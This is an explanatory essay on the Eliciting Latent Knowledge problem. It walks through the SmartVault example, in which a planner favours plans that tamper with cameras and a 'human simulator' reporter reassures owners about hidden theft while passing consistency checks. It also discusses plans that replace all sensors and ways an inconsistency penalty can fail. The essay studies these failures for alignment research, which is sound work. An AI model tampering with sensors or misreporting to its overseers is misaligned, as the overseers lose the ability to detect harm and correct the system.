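# Whether an AI's reporter can pass consistency checks while hiding sensor tampering in a monitored vault

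## The monitored vault, the predictor and the reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that predicts events often has to work out facts that never appear in its predictions, and these facts are its latent knowledge. The problem is to train the model to state them truthfully when people ask, even when people could not catch a false answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report on 14 December 2021.

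In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault against a robber, and the owners watch through a camera. Some of the system's possible actions would corrupt the camera's picture so that the diamond appears safe after the robber has taken it. The owners want to ask the system whether this has happened and get a true answer. They cannot check its answer against the vault itself, so some proposals check whether its answers are consistent with one another. The dispute is over whether a system could hide tampering and still give consistent answers.

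### How a search for good video selects tampering

The building, which Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault, is full of sensors, and of actuators that the system uses to act on the room. Some sequences of actions are simple enough for anyone to follow, but many of the useful ones are far too intricate, which is why the owners want an AI.

The system has two parts, a predictor and a planner. The predictor is a trained model that takes in the first part of a video and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The planner is a search procedure that runs many candidate sequences through the predictor, scores each predicted video, and carries out the sequence whose video scores best. The scores come from another model, which learns to reproduce human evaluators' judgements of a sample of predicted videos. Nobody has to understand the actions, because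 the evaluators only need to recognise a safe diamond on a screen.

Suppose the best real defence against a skilled robber keeps the diamond on its pedestal nine times out of ten. Another candidate sequence loads a recording of yesterday's diamond into the camera's feed. The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will then show a diamond on a pedestal every time, so the recording scores higher and the planner chooses it. A weaker predictor might not have predicted that the trick would work. No part of the system needs a motive to deceive anyone for this to happen, because the score depends only on the video and the planner will choose a plan with a better video over one that better protects the diamond.

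Christiano had already described a version of this scenario in *My research methodology* (2021), where the plan covertly gathers resources, uses them to hack the cameras, and produces a fiction that looks better than any future the system could really bring about. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler version in which the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system there learns by trial and error instead of by planning, but it also comes to favor tampering, because it earns more reward by letting the thief tape up the photograph than by stopping the theft.

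Christiano and colleagues do not object to installing more cameras, perhaps watching each other, but they do not want to rely on them. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is in an arms race with that system. A human inspector inside the vault is one more sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. The owners could also refuse to build anything that picks plans nobody understands, but the worry is that such systems will work well enough for somebody to deploy them anyway.

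### A second output for questions

The way the trick works gives a reason for hope. The predictor can only predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robber has taken it if its internal computation somehow reflects the recording in the feed. In a loose sense, then, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. People also understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. If the evaluators could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a true "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

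Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages. The first figures out what is going on, and the second turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached after the first stage. It shares all of that stage's computation but produces an answer in words instead of a video.

Training the reporter requires labelled examples, but nobody has reliable labels for the cases that matter, so the baseline method uses easy ones. A weak AI operates the actuators in ways that people can follow from the video and the list of actions. It occasionally tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone can tell. Humans answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope that what it has learned carries over to plans that no human can follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already computed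 what happened, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer a question about it may be to translate that result into human language.

An appendix gives the training procedure in pseudocode. In that version, the predictor compresses each situation into a list of numbers, $z$. Each training step draws a recorded case, which consists of the video before, the actions, and the video after. A human looks at all three and poses a question that seems to have a clear answer. The predictor computes $z$ from the same three items, and the reporter answers the question using $z$. The human then assigns the answer a loss, which is zero if the answer is good and positive otherwise, and training adjusts the reporter to lower the average loss. The human never sees $z$ or visits the vault, so the feedback can reflect only what a person can conclude from the two videos and the list of actions.

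### Bayes nets

What the reporter learns from this feedback depends on how the predictor works inside and on how the humans arrive at their answers. Christiano and colleagues model both as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and each variable comes with a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it (its parents). Multiplying the entries together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

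$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A simple Bayes net for the vault has three variables, which are whether the diamond is there, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and whether the video shows a diamond. The first two each have an arrow to the third. Suppose the diamond is there with probability 0.9, and tampering has a probability of 0.01 whether or not the diamond is there. A working camera shows what is there, and one that has been tampered with always shows a diamond. The video can therefore show a diamond either because the diamond is there (probability 0.9) or because it is gone and the camera has been tampered with (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If the video shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is gone is 0.001 / 0.901, or about one in 900.

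Working backwards like this from an observation to its causes is called inference. With three variables it takes a line of arithmetic. In a large net it can take a huge amount of computation, because in principle one has to compute the probability of every possible world, so a realistic system would approximate.

The predictor's net has the action sequence at the top and the two parts of the video at the bottom. All the other variables sit between them, from "Is the diamond in the room?" down to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a prediction, the model fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The humans have their own net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the remaining variables, and use the relevant ones to answer questions.

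Neither real neural networks nor people are Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues expect any real predictor to be a messy mixture of heuristics, correlations and several kinds of reasoning. They defend the simplification by arguing that some of that reasoning will probably resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a training method to get honest answers from a messy predictor but fail on a simple one. They acknowledge that the messiness may change how large a model has to be before problems appear. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the researchers also try modelling the predictor in other ways, such as logical deduction from premises that a neural network generates.

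### Two reporters with the same training loss

The developers want the reporter to be the direct translator, which fills in each variable in the human net by applying a function to the predictor's variables. The report's example is the diamond's location. A human might have one variable for this, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for every position $(x, y, z)$ in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The reporter can then translate with a simple loop that goes through the positions, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options those coordinates fall under, and sets the human variable to that option. After filling in the human variables this way, the reporter answers the question from them as a human would.

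Nobody can precisely specify these functions for real systems, and Christiano and colleagues say they cannot even show that the functions must exist. The intuition for their existence is that both nets predict the same world well, so each must correspond to that world somehow, and a translation would go from the predictor's net to the world and then to the human net. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, calls learning this mapping the core difficulty.

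The bad reporter, the human simulator, takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor. It then runs the human's own inference on them and reports the result. It therefore fills in the human variables with what a person would believe after watching that video, while the direct translator fills them in with what a person should believe.

In the three-variable net, the direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. Suppose the planner proposes the sequence that loads a recording into the feed, and the predictor's net gives tampering a probability of 1 and theft a probability of 0.95 under that sequence. The recording shows a diamond whether or not the real one has been stolen, so the video is no evidence about the diamond, and the probability of theft stays at 0.95. The direct translator answers that the diamond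 is probably gone. A human who cannot make sense of the actions uses the ordinary rates, sees a diamond on the screen, and puts the chance of theft at one in 900, so the human simulator, which gives the human's answer, says the diamond is almost certainly there.

To show that the problem doesn't depend on vagueness about diamonds, Christiano and colleagues also construct it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Their imaginary humans see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To find the probability that such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there.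 The human simulator computes the block counts that the humans would see, runs their inference on those counts, and reports the probability they would reach, without ever checking the histories for the pattern. Both reporters are short, well-defined programs.

Both reporters go through the baseline training, which contains only episodes in which humans can tell what happened. In every episode, then, a human's belief about what happened would be correct.

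| What happens | What the video shows | Is it in the training set? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber in full view | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond after covering the lens with an obviously fake picture | A crude photograph of a diamond | Yes | No | No |
| A plan that no human can follow replaces the feed, and the robber takes the diamond | The diamond | No, because humans would mislabel it | No | Yes |

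The two reporters give identical answers on every labelled example, so they have identical loss and nothing in the training data favours either one. Which one training produces depends on the quirks of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the reporter step by step to reduce its loss. Holden Karnofsky, who commented on drafts of the report, makes the same point without the nets in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). He writes that answering as a human judge would is the same as answering truthfully as long as humans can understand everything going on, and that the two differ when humans cannot.

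The direct translator ties with the human simulator only when the labels are perfect. Human labellers make mistakes, and the human simulator reproduces them, so it earns the lower loss on each mislabelled example. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside. They see several plausible ways to make labels very accurate, and they argue that a method which reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would also tolerate some small rate of error. That seems a fair way to divide the problem, although assuming perfect labels favours the direct translator.

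A human simulator would leave the owners no better off than before. The planner would discard every plan whose tampering a human could have spotted and keep those whose tampering a human could not, and the reporter would give a reassuring answer about each one it kept. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the two names to explain what can go wrong when people train language models on imperfect feedback.

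### The worst-case method

The argument so far is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it might fail, here one where the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the method ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's world is incoherent. If that fails, the world counts as a counterexample, however improbable it is, and the builder needs a new method.

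Christiano's *My research methodology* describes one case in which a breaker's story failed this sort of scrutiny. In the story, an AI simulates the physics of its surroundings in fine detail, which is impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. A more complicated version of the story held up.

Christiano and colleagues hold methods to this standard because they fear that a technique that works on AI systems of roughly human ability will break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The standard is also quick to apply, since researchers can reject an idea on paper much faster than they can run an experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

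A commenter on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* made the complaint more sharply: researchers who keep conditioning on speculative dangers end up with a tiny, contorted set of possible solutions, having thrown out simple methods that experiments might have vindicated. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to answer a counterexample with experimental evidence. Both have a point. A counterexample shows that training could produce a reporter that answers falsely, but not how often it would. That is worth knowing for a method that has to hold up against systems nobody has built yet, but it is almost no use for predicting how any particular model will turn out.

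In the report, Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what makes the problem difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center was offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that got past its existing counterexamples.

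The builder next proposes better training data, but this is not enough. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and then labels the results. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the people watching think only of 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the people watching now gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training. The breaker responds with a better imitator, which does the most thorough inference it can with human concepts and so checks for all hundred weaknesses. That reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it fails on the first attack that relies on something outside human understanding, such as an unknown fact about transistors that lets the system corrupt the camera's memory.

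Further rounds, in which AI assistants extend what the humans understand, ended the same way. Christiano and colleagues concluded that training needs not only new labels but also a regularizer, a penalty that favours one kind of reporter among those that fit the labels equally well. Some of the regularizers they consider penalise a reporter's complexity or the computation it uses. These rely on translating being simpler or needing less computation than simulating a person, which is not true in general. Another runs the predictor on many inputs and penalises a reporter whose answers are believable individually but inconsistent with one another.

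## When unreported tampering counts as a failure of honesty

A reporter can leave out a flickering bulb, or a theft that the predictor itself failed to foresee, without being dishonest. A check on its answers therefore needs a standard for which omissions it should catch. Christiano and colleagues set such a standard for the breaker in their research game, who has to describe a model that understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

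One qualifying plan removes the diamond from the vault and puts a convincing fake on the pedestal. The predictor forecasts that the video will show a diamond because the fake is there, so it very likely represents the swap. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room", it has the information to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" A human simulator, which reports what someone watching the video would believe, would answer "yes" no matter how simple the question or how good the predictor.

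The standard is deliberately lenient. It excludes every case in which reasonable people could disagree about whether the model made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues would regard a method that failed only in such cases as a very promising step.

### What the predictor has to know

A correct forecast of the faked picture, which is again the evidence that the predictor knows about tampering, does not always show such knowledge, because a forecast can be right by luck. Imagine a crude predictor that has data from 400 nights with the diamond on its pedestal and gives a 99% probability to seeing it there tomorrow, whatever the plan. If tomorrow's plan fakes the feed, this predictor's forecast will be correct even though it knows nothing about the tampering.

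An appendix to the report has a longer list of signs of knowledge, and two of them are relevant to this case. One is that the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have had if the other answer had been true. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the camera showed, a 99% forecast of a diamond has a loss of $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, when the feed is faked. If nobody had touched the feed and the robber had emptied the pedestal, the same forecast would have had a loss of $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6.

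The crude predictor shows that gap too, but it lacks the other sign, a feature inside its computation that reliably varies with the tampering and is responsible for the low loss. A competent predictor has such a feature. If the step that loads the recording is deleted, the competent predictor's forecast changes to an empty pedestal, while the crude predictor's stays the same.

Christiano and colleagues don't offer these signs as a definition. They don't expect a formal one until somebody solves the problem, and they rely on human judgement until then. That judgement is good enough for rejecting training methods, because the breaker can specify a predictor that plainly has the feature, but it would be a poor basis for certifying a particular model as honest.

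### Whether predicting talk amounts to understanding

Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies their terms. This test is meant to separate two readings of "Is there a diamond in the room?", the literal one and "Do people believe there is a diamond in the room?" The two readings have the same answer in every labelled episode, but their answers can differ in hypothetical stories. If people are told that a hacked camera shows a diamond while the real one is in the robber's pocket, they will say that the diamond is not in the room. A model that predicts this reply seems to have learned which reading they intend.

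A commenter on the report disagreed. The person in the example has just heard that the diamond is in the robber's pocket, and accepts this for the sake of the question. The model can therefore predict the "no" by working out what the person now believes, without representing where the diamond really is, so the example shows only that the model knows how people talk. If the predictor is one huge network of low-level variables, nothing in it may correspond to the diamond's location.

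More elaborate stories help a little. If a story includes a guard who trusts the camera, and the model is asked whether the guard is right, it has to distinguish the guard's belief from the facts. But a person who has just heard the story will believe the facts it states, so no story can separate its facts from that person's beliefs. The objection is therefore partly right, because the condition does not show that the predictor has ever connected the word "diamond" with its own variables for the vault. The direct translator would supply that connection, so requiring it in advance would assume that the problem is already solved.

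The condition rules out the excuse that the question was unclear. The predictor represents a sequence of events in which the diamond leaves the building, and it can predict that people would call the diamond gone if they heard an accurate account of those events. Christiano and colleagues' longer list also requires that the model would answer correctly wherever humans can establish the facts, if doing so lowered its loss. This ties the words to real vaults as well as to verbal accounts. It is doubtful whether all this amounts to understanding, and therefore whether "honesty" is the right word. Even so, the system gave the owners a false "yes" when it had the information needed to answer correctly.

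### Swaps, slow replacements and plain questions

An answer is unambiguously wrong when the question concerns something concrete and the case is a central one. People need to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, but not how it left the vault. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one has clearly stolen it. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with a robber who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. It is unclear whether the diamond on the pedestal at the end is the owner's, so a reporter that says "yes, it is still there" has not clearly erred.

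The reporter would be wrong to add that nothing had happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that even an AI that thinks of the world as constantly changing fields should agree that a chair is the same one someone sat on a minute ago. If somebody swapped the chair at 7:05 for an identical-looking one, it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is also false if somebody replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, although people may then disagree about whether it is the same chair. So when identity is unclear, the owners can ask why the object still looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to theft: if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after the robber has acted, it seems plausible to define the action as "not stealing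 the diamond".

Christiano and colleagues use the term narrow elicitation for getting true answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to teach new concepts or describe events that people have no way to ask about.

Their example of the boundary is a man called Bob with tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine influenced a neuron. The AI may attribute this to randomness, since people expect no further explanation of a random choice. Alice then asks for the capital of France. Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it. People would normally explain this answer by saying that he learned it at school, and here it would be unambiguously wrong for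 the AI to give that explanation.

The demand on the reporter is therefore quite small. It may attribute a strange event to chance or to something beyond human understanding, as long as it does not give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false. If it says "The picture shows a diamond for reasons you would not understand," the owners learn very little, but enough to reject the plan.

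Christiano and colleagues think such answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can settle the hard questions later. In a future that is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive and healthy.

### Tampering that no human could detect

Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but it may still seem harmless. If people can never tell the tampered outcome from the untampered one, and the tampering has not damaged their sanity, it is hard to say what makes the tampered outcome worse. For example, an owner who only ever looks at the diamond gets as much from a perfect fake.

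Christiano accepts much of this and sees it as a reason to be content with narrow elicitation, but he replies that some tampering still matters. There have to be actual happy people working out what they want, not just footage of them. The diamond in the vault stands in for these people. Christiano and colleagues list several ways a future could look fine on video without being fine. The camera may be pointing at a moving picture. The figures in front of it may be automata, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these scenes would look normal only because someone had worked hard to make it look that way.

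Replacing people with automata seems like no change to spectators, but the people replaced have lost everything. The objection is based only on the experience of people watching the video. It still applies to a diamond that nobody will ever sell or test, which is why Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to show that the model hid "something that matters".

The proviso about sanity concerns a harm that narrow elicitation leaves out. In another of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement to show one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. Nobody looking back over those years can see anything wrong, and a reporter can meet the narrow standard without ever mentioning the advertisement.

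Christiano and colleagues hope instead to deal with this by averaging the viewer's judgments over many possible futures. Today, the viewer has no strong preference between that advertisement and the many others they might have watched. In almost all the futures where they watch a different one, they think the paperclip outcome is pretty bad. Averaging would therefore show that the manipulated future is an outlier, even if nobody could explain how the manipulation worked. Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess and say it needs much more work. Until that work is done, owners could still be seriously manipulated even if their reporter were perfectly honest in the narrow sense.

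### Concealment without a wish to deceive

None of the three conditions involves a motive. Christiano and colleagues want answers about the outside world, such as whether the camera shows what is in the room, and they contrast these with claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the human simulator works out answers for itself from the predictor's inputs, much as a human would, instead of looking them up in the predictor's picture of events. A common misreading is that it has learned the goal of looking good to people. If the labels contain no mistakes, a reporter has little reason to learn to predict what a human thinks, because that adds a step to working out the answer, and it would have to learn to reason like a human either way. But practice on questions humans can answer does not teach it to answer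 harder ones. When faced with tampering that no human could spot, it says "yes" because its own reasoning leads to that answer.

This makes the condition about knowledge awkward to apply. The predictor represents the tampering, but the reporter never uses that representation, so no single component both represents the tampering and reports that there was none. Similarly, a company's press office might reassure the public from old newspaper reports while its engineers know that the bridge is cracked. The press officers may be sincere, but the company has still given the public a false account of something it knew. Christiano and colleagues likewise apply their conditions to the whole model.

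The reporter may still have a motive for leaving tampering unreported. The same essay grants that a model is more likely to learn to predict human opinion when the labels show more human biases. The Alignment Research Center told entrants to its prize contest that a successful method should either explain why a model would not learn to strategize about minimizing its loss, or work even if it did.

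*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* notes that either the robber or the AI might tamper with the cameras. The true answer about the diamond is the same in both cases, but the predictor is less likely to know it when the robber acts alone. Suppose the predictor predicts that a trap will stop the robber, but the robber gets past it and leaves a fake diamond. The screen still shows a diamond, as predicted, and the reporter's "yes" is an honest mistake. That excuse is much weaker when the vault's own plan includes the tampering, because the planner chose the plan based on a forecast that depended on the tampering. In mixed cases, the robber covers the lens and the planner has chosen a plan that allows it. If the predictor predicted that the lens would be covered, the reporter should disclose it, no matter who covered it.

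### The "Matrix" plans

The hardest cases for the condition about knowledge are plans that replace all the sensors first and do the harm later. The Alignment Research Center asks that proposed methods handle tampering that no further action can reveal, because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and the actuators. Some researchers call such a plan "going into the matrix" and argue that even the direct translator could miss a theft that happens during it.

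The plan begins by feeding every sensor the data it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. The diamond is still on its pedestal at this point. The rest of the plan can be anything that keeps the sensors cut off, so in some versions a robber later takes the diamond and in others nobody touches it. An efficient predictor may stop tracking the real diamond, whose position no longer affects any sensor, and reuse the same variable for the diamond in the simulated feed. Its forecasts remain perfect. The direct translator reads the only diamond variable and answers "yes" for every version of the plan, including those with a theft.

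That answer to a straightforward question is wrong, but the predictor does not know better. Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge support this conclusion because they require the fact in question to affect the loss, and the real diamond's location no longer does. We can therefore infer from a successful forecast that the predictor knows about the fakery, but not always that it knows about the theft the fakery hides.

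The owners can still catch the plan by asking "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" The predictor can safely reuse its diamond variable only because it represents that the sensors will stay cut off, so it contains the information needed to answer. A reporter that answered "no" would meet all three conditions for a clear failure. The owners should ask about the sensors at every stage of a plan and reject it at the first sign of tampering, even if the diamond is still safe.

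Another plan may require yet another question. Suppose a plan involves building a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. Someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose without being able to predict his next move. Similarly, the predictor might predict that the sensors will keep showing a safe diamond without predicting how the second AI will arrange this. It may then have no variable for whether anyone has replaced the sensors, and the owners would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of replacing the sensors. In each of these cases, the owners could expose the plan by asking the right question, but nobody has shown that a finite list of questions would expose every such plan.

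The argument that a system cannot use facts it does not know to plot against its owners is persuasive if the same network does both the predicting and the planning. In the vault, however, the planner is a separate search that can find a plan whose harm the predictor never represented. Giving the reporter access to the planner's computation would help if the planner had worked out why the plan succeeds, but a planner that only tries action sequences and keeps the highest-scoring one has no such knowledge for the reporter to translate.

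## What consistency checks compare

Asking the reporter whether anyone has tampered with the sensors only helps if the owners can tell a true answer from a false one. When a plan is too intricate for them to follow, they don't know the correct answer. A consistency check instead compares the reporter's answers with each other and with the owners' general knowledge of how cameras, robbers and diamonds behave. A check can cover one plan or many thousands, and the number matters a great deal if the reporter is a human simulator.

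### Many questions about one plan

A single-input check puts several questions about the same situation and looks for answers that cannot all be true. For one of the vault's plans, the owners might ask:

- Is the diamond on the pedestal?
- Is the diamond in the robber's bag?
- Has anyone tampered with the camera?
- How likely is it that the diamond is gone?

A reporter contradicts itself if it reports that the diamond is both on the pedestal and in the bag. The check also works on probabilities. In the simple three-variable net, the camera can show a diamond that is actually gone only if someone has tampered with the camera. So when the video shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is gone cannot be higher than the probability of tampering.

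The human simulator passes this check automatically. Given a video that shows the diamond, it puts the chance that the diamond is gone at one in 900, or 0.11%, and the chance of tampering at 0.01/0.901, or 1.1%. For the plan that loads a recording into the feed, the direct translator gives 95% and 100%. Both pairs of numbers satisfy the rule, although the two reporters strongly disagree about whether the diamond is gone.

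Christiano gave the general reason in an earlier essay, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. He modelled the human as having a set of possible histories $s$, a probability $P$ for each, and a rule $O$ for what each history would look like on camera. When the video is $\omega$, the reporter that imitates the human answers a question $q$ with

$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

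The reporter uses the owners' question only at the last step. It computes every answer about this video from the same probability distribution over histories, so the answers are consistent with each other.

People contradict themselves, and a human simulator that redid a rough inference for each question might too. Training against those contradictions would only produce a more consistent human simulator.

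The owners could instead read all the answers together and judge whether the story makes sense, which Christiano and colleagues mention as another consistency check. This probably favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, because it tells the story a person would find most believable after watching the video. The direct translator's story is that the diamond vanished while the video looked normal.

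### One question about many plans

A cross-input check looks for patterns in the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the owners collect 90,000 plans whose predicted videos all show the diamond, and ask about each one, "Is the diamond really there?" They estimate that about one in 900 of these videos hides a theft, so they expect about 100 answers of "no". A human simulator that always gives the human's most likely answer will say "yes" all 90,000 times. Each answer is reasonable given its video, but together they imply that none of the videos hides a theft, which contradicts the owners' estimate.

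Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "myopic" because it works on each input separately, looking for the answer that would convince a person about that input without checking that its answers are consistent across inputs. The direct translator doesn't need such a check, because all its answers come from the predictor's single model of the world.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two situations whose videos are identical, although the diamond is gone in one of them. The human simulator has to answer "yes" in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The owners cannot mark any of these answers right or wrong, because they cannot tell which situation is which. But they may be able to notice that a reporter never gives different answers when the videos are identical.

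The crude simulator in the 90,000-plan example is easy to repair. It can pick an answer at random using the human's probabilities, instead of always giving the likeliest one, and stick to that pick for every other question about the same video. It will then say "no" about 100 times, as the owners expect, but the thefts it reports will be unrelated to the real ones. Counting answers to one question is therefore a weak test, so Christiano and colleagues look at subtler patterns. For example, given two nearly identical plans, the reporter might describe tampering only in the one where it is obvious. Its reports of tampering might also correlate oddly with its reports that the diamond is safe.

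### ARC's inconsistency penalty

An appendix to the report turns the idea into a training procedure. One round of it goes as follows.

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in ordinary language, and list all its possible values. The quantity might be where the diamond is after ten minutes and again after eleven, with four values: in the room both times, only at ten, only at eleven, or neither time.
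2. Draw an opening video and a sequence of actions, and run the predictor on them to get one way events might turn out.
3. Ask the reporter which value on the list best describes that outcome, and add one to the count for that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then divide each count by the total to get a probability distribution over the values.
5. Show a human the quantity, the values and the distribution. The human returns a penalty, which is higher the less plausible it is that a predictor with an honest reporter would produce that distribution.
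6. Multiply the penalty by a constant $\lambda$ and add it to the reporter's ordinary loss.

The reporter then trains on the total

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{inconsistency}}$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ comes from the easy, labelled episodes and the pseudocode sets $\lambda$ to 0.1.

Suppose that over 10,000 runs the reporter says the diamond is in the room at both ten and eleven minutes in 8,900 cases, only at ten in 100, only at eleven in 20, and at neither time in 980. By these answers, a diamond that is there at ten minutes is still there at eleven about 99% of the time (8,900 of 9,000 cases), and a missing one comes back 2% of the time. The human might ask about the 20 that came back but would probably let the rest pass. Now suppose a reporter picks its answer for each time independently and says "in the room" nine times out of ten. Its counts, in the same order,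 will be close to 8,100, 900, 900 and 100. A human would mark this reporter down heavily because a diamond in its answers is 90% likely to be in the room whether or not it was there a minute earlier, even though each answer is possible on its own, since diamonds do sometimes leave a room or return to it.

The procedure does not require anyone to know where the diamond was in any of the 10,000 runs, so it can include the plans that no human understands and the labels cannot cover.

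If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters tie on $L_{\text{answers}}$ and training should favour whichever has the lower penalty. If there are errors, the human simulator gets a lower $L_{\text{answers}}$ by reproducing them, so the direct translator's penalty has to be low enough to make up the difference. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and disagreeing with it adds a loss of 1 on that example. The direct translator's $L_{\text{answers}}$ is then 0.001 higher, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ its penalty has to be more than 0.01 below the human simulator's for its total loss to be lower.

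The sampling could take a lot of compute. Christiano and colleagues care more about conditional probabilities than overall frequencies, and a condition may rarely hold. If it holds in one plan in 10,000, collecting 100 relevant cases takes a million runs of the predictor. They say a practical version would need a better way to find such cases. It would also have to look for tests the current reporter is likely to fail, since picking tests at random would waste most of the effort.

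### What the owners know and what they get wrong

The human in step 5 needs some basis for calling a distribution implausible. In the simplest version, Christiano and colleagues suppose that people know certain conditional probabilities, at least roughly and on average. A reporter counts as consistent if its answers match those probabilities. For example, people know that objects tend to stay put, so a block's position at one moment should be a good guide to its position at the next. In other cases, people may know only that one event makes another more likely, that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two events are nearly independent once a third is fixed.

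This makes it possible to say when a human simulator will fail. Let $v$ stand for everything a person can see of a case, meaning the actions and both parts of the video, and let $h$ stand for a full setting of the variables in the human's net. A human simulator that picks its answers at random in the way described above will, over many cases, produce the distribution

$$Q_{\text{sim}}(h,v)=P_{\text{pred}}(v)\,P_{\text{hum}}(h\mid v)$$

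The predictor determines how often each video comes up, $P_{\text{pred}}(v)$, and the human's inference supplies the other factor, $P_{\text{hum}}(h\mid v)$. If the owners are right about how often each video comes up, then $P_{\text{pred}}(v)=P_{\text{hum}}(v)$ and the product is $P_{\text{hum}}(h,v)$. The human simulator's answers then agree with everything the owners believe. Christiano and colleagues likewise explain that the human simulator is consistent partly because it searches for consistent explanations and partly because the videos really do have the correlations that people expect.

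So comparing answers with the owners' beliefs can expose a perfect human simulator only where the owners are wrong about what the camera will show. But the direct translator's answers will clash with their beliefs there too. Suppose the 90,000 plans came from the planner, which selects for good video, and 30,000 of them hide a theft. The direct translator answers "no" 30,000 times and the human simulator about 100 times. An owner who expected 100 will find the direct translator's answers absurd, even though they are correct.

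The problem is general if the penalty measures the overall distance between the reporter's answers and the owners' beliefs. One standard measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, splits into two parts:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{hum}})=D\big(P_{\text{pred}}(v)\,\|\,P_{\text{hum}}(v)\big)+\sum_v P_{\text{pred}}(v)\,D\big(Q(h\mid v)\,\|\,P_{\text{hum}}(h\mid v)\big)$$

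The part before the plus sign depends only on the videos, so it is the same for both reporters. The part after it is zero for the human simulator, and it is positive for the direct translator whenever the predictor has information that a viewer would not. Among reporters whose answers fit the predicted videos, the human simulator is closest to the owners' beliefs, so this kind of penalty would favor the reporter it was meant to catch.

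That is presumably why the pseudocode has the human judge how plausible the answers would be if the reporter were honest. The predictor may know more than the human does, and a thoughtful owner might expect a planner searching for good video to find many fakes. Christiano and colleagues want the human to weigh two explanations of a strange pattern. Either the world has this pattern for reasons the human doesn't understand, or the reporter is using a different model from the one that made the predictions. A useful check would pick out patterns that the second explanation fits much better.

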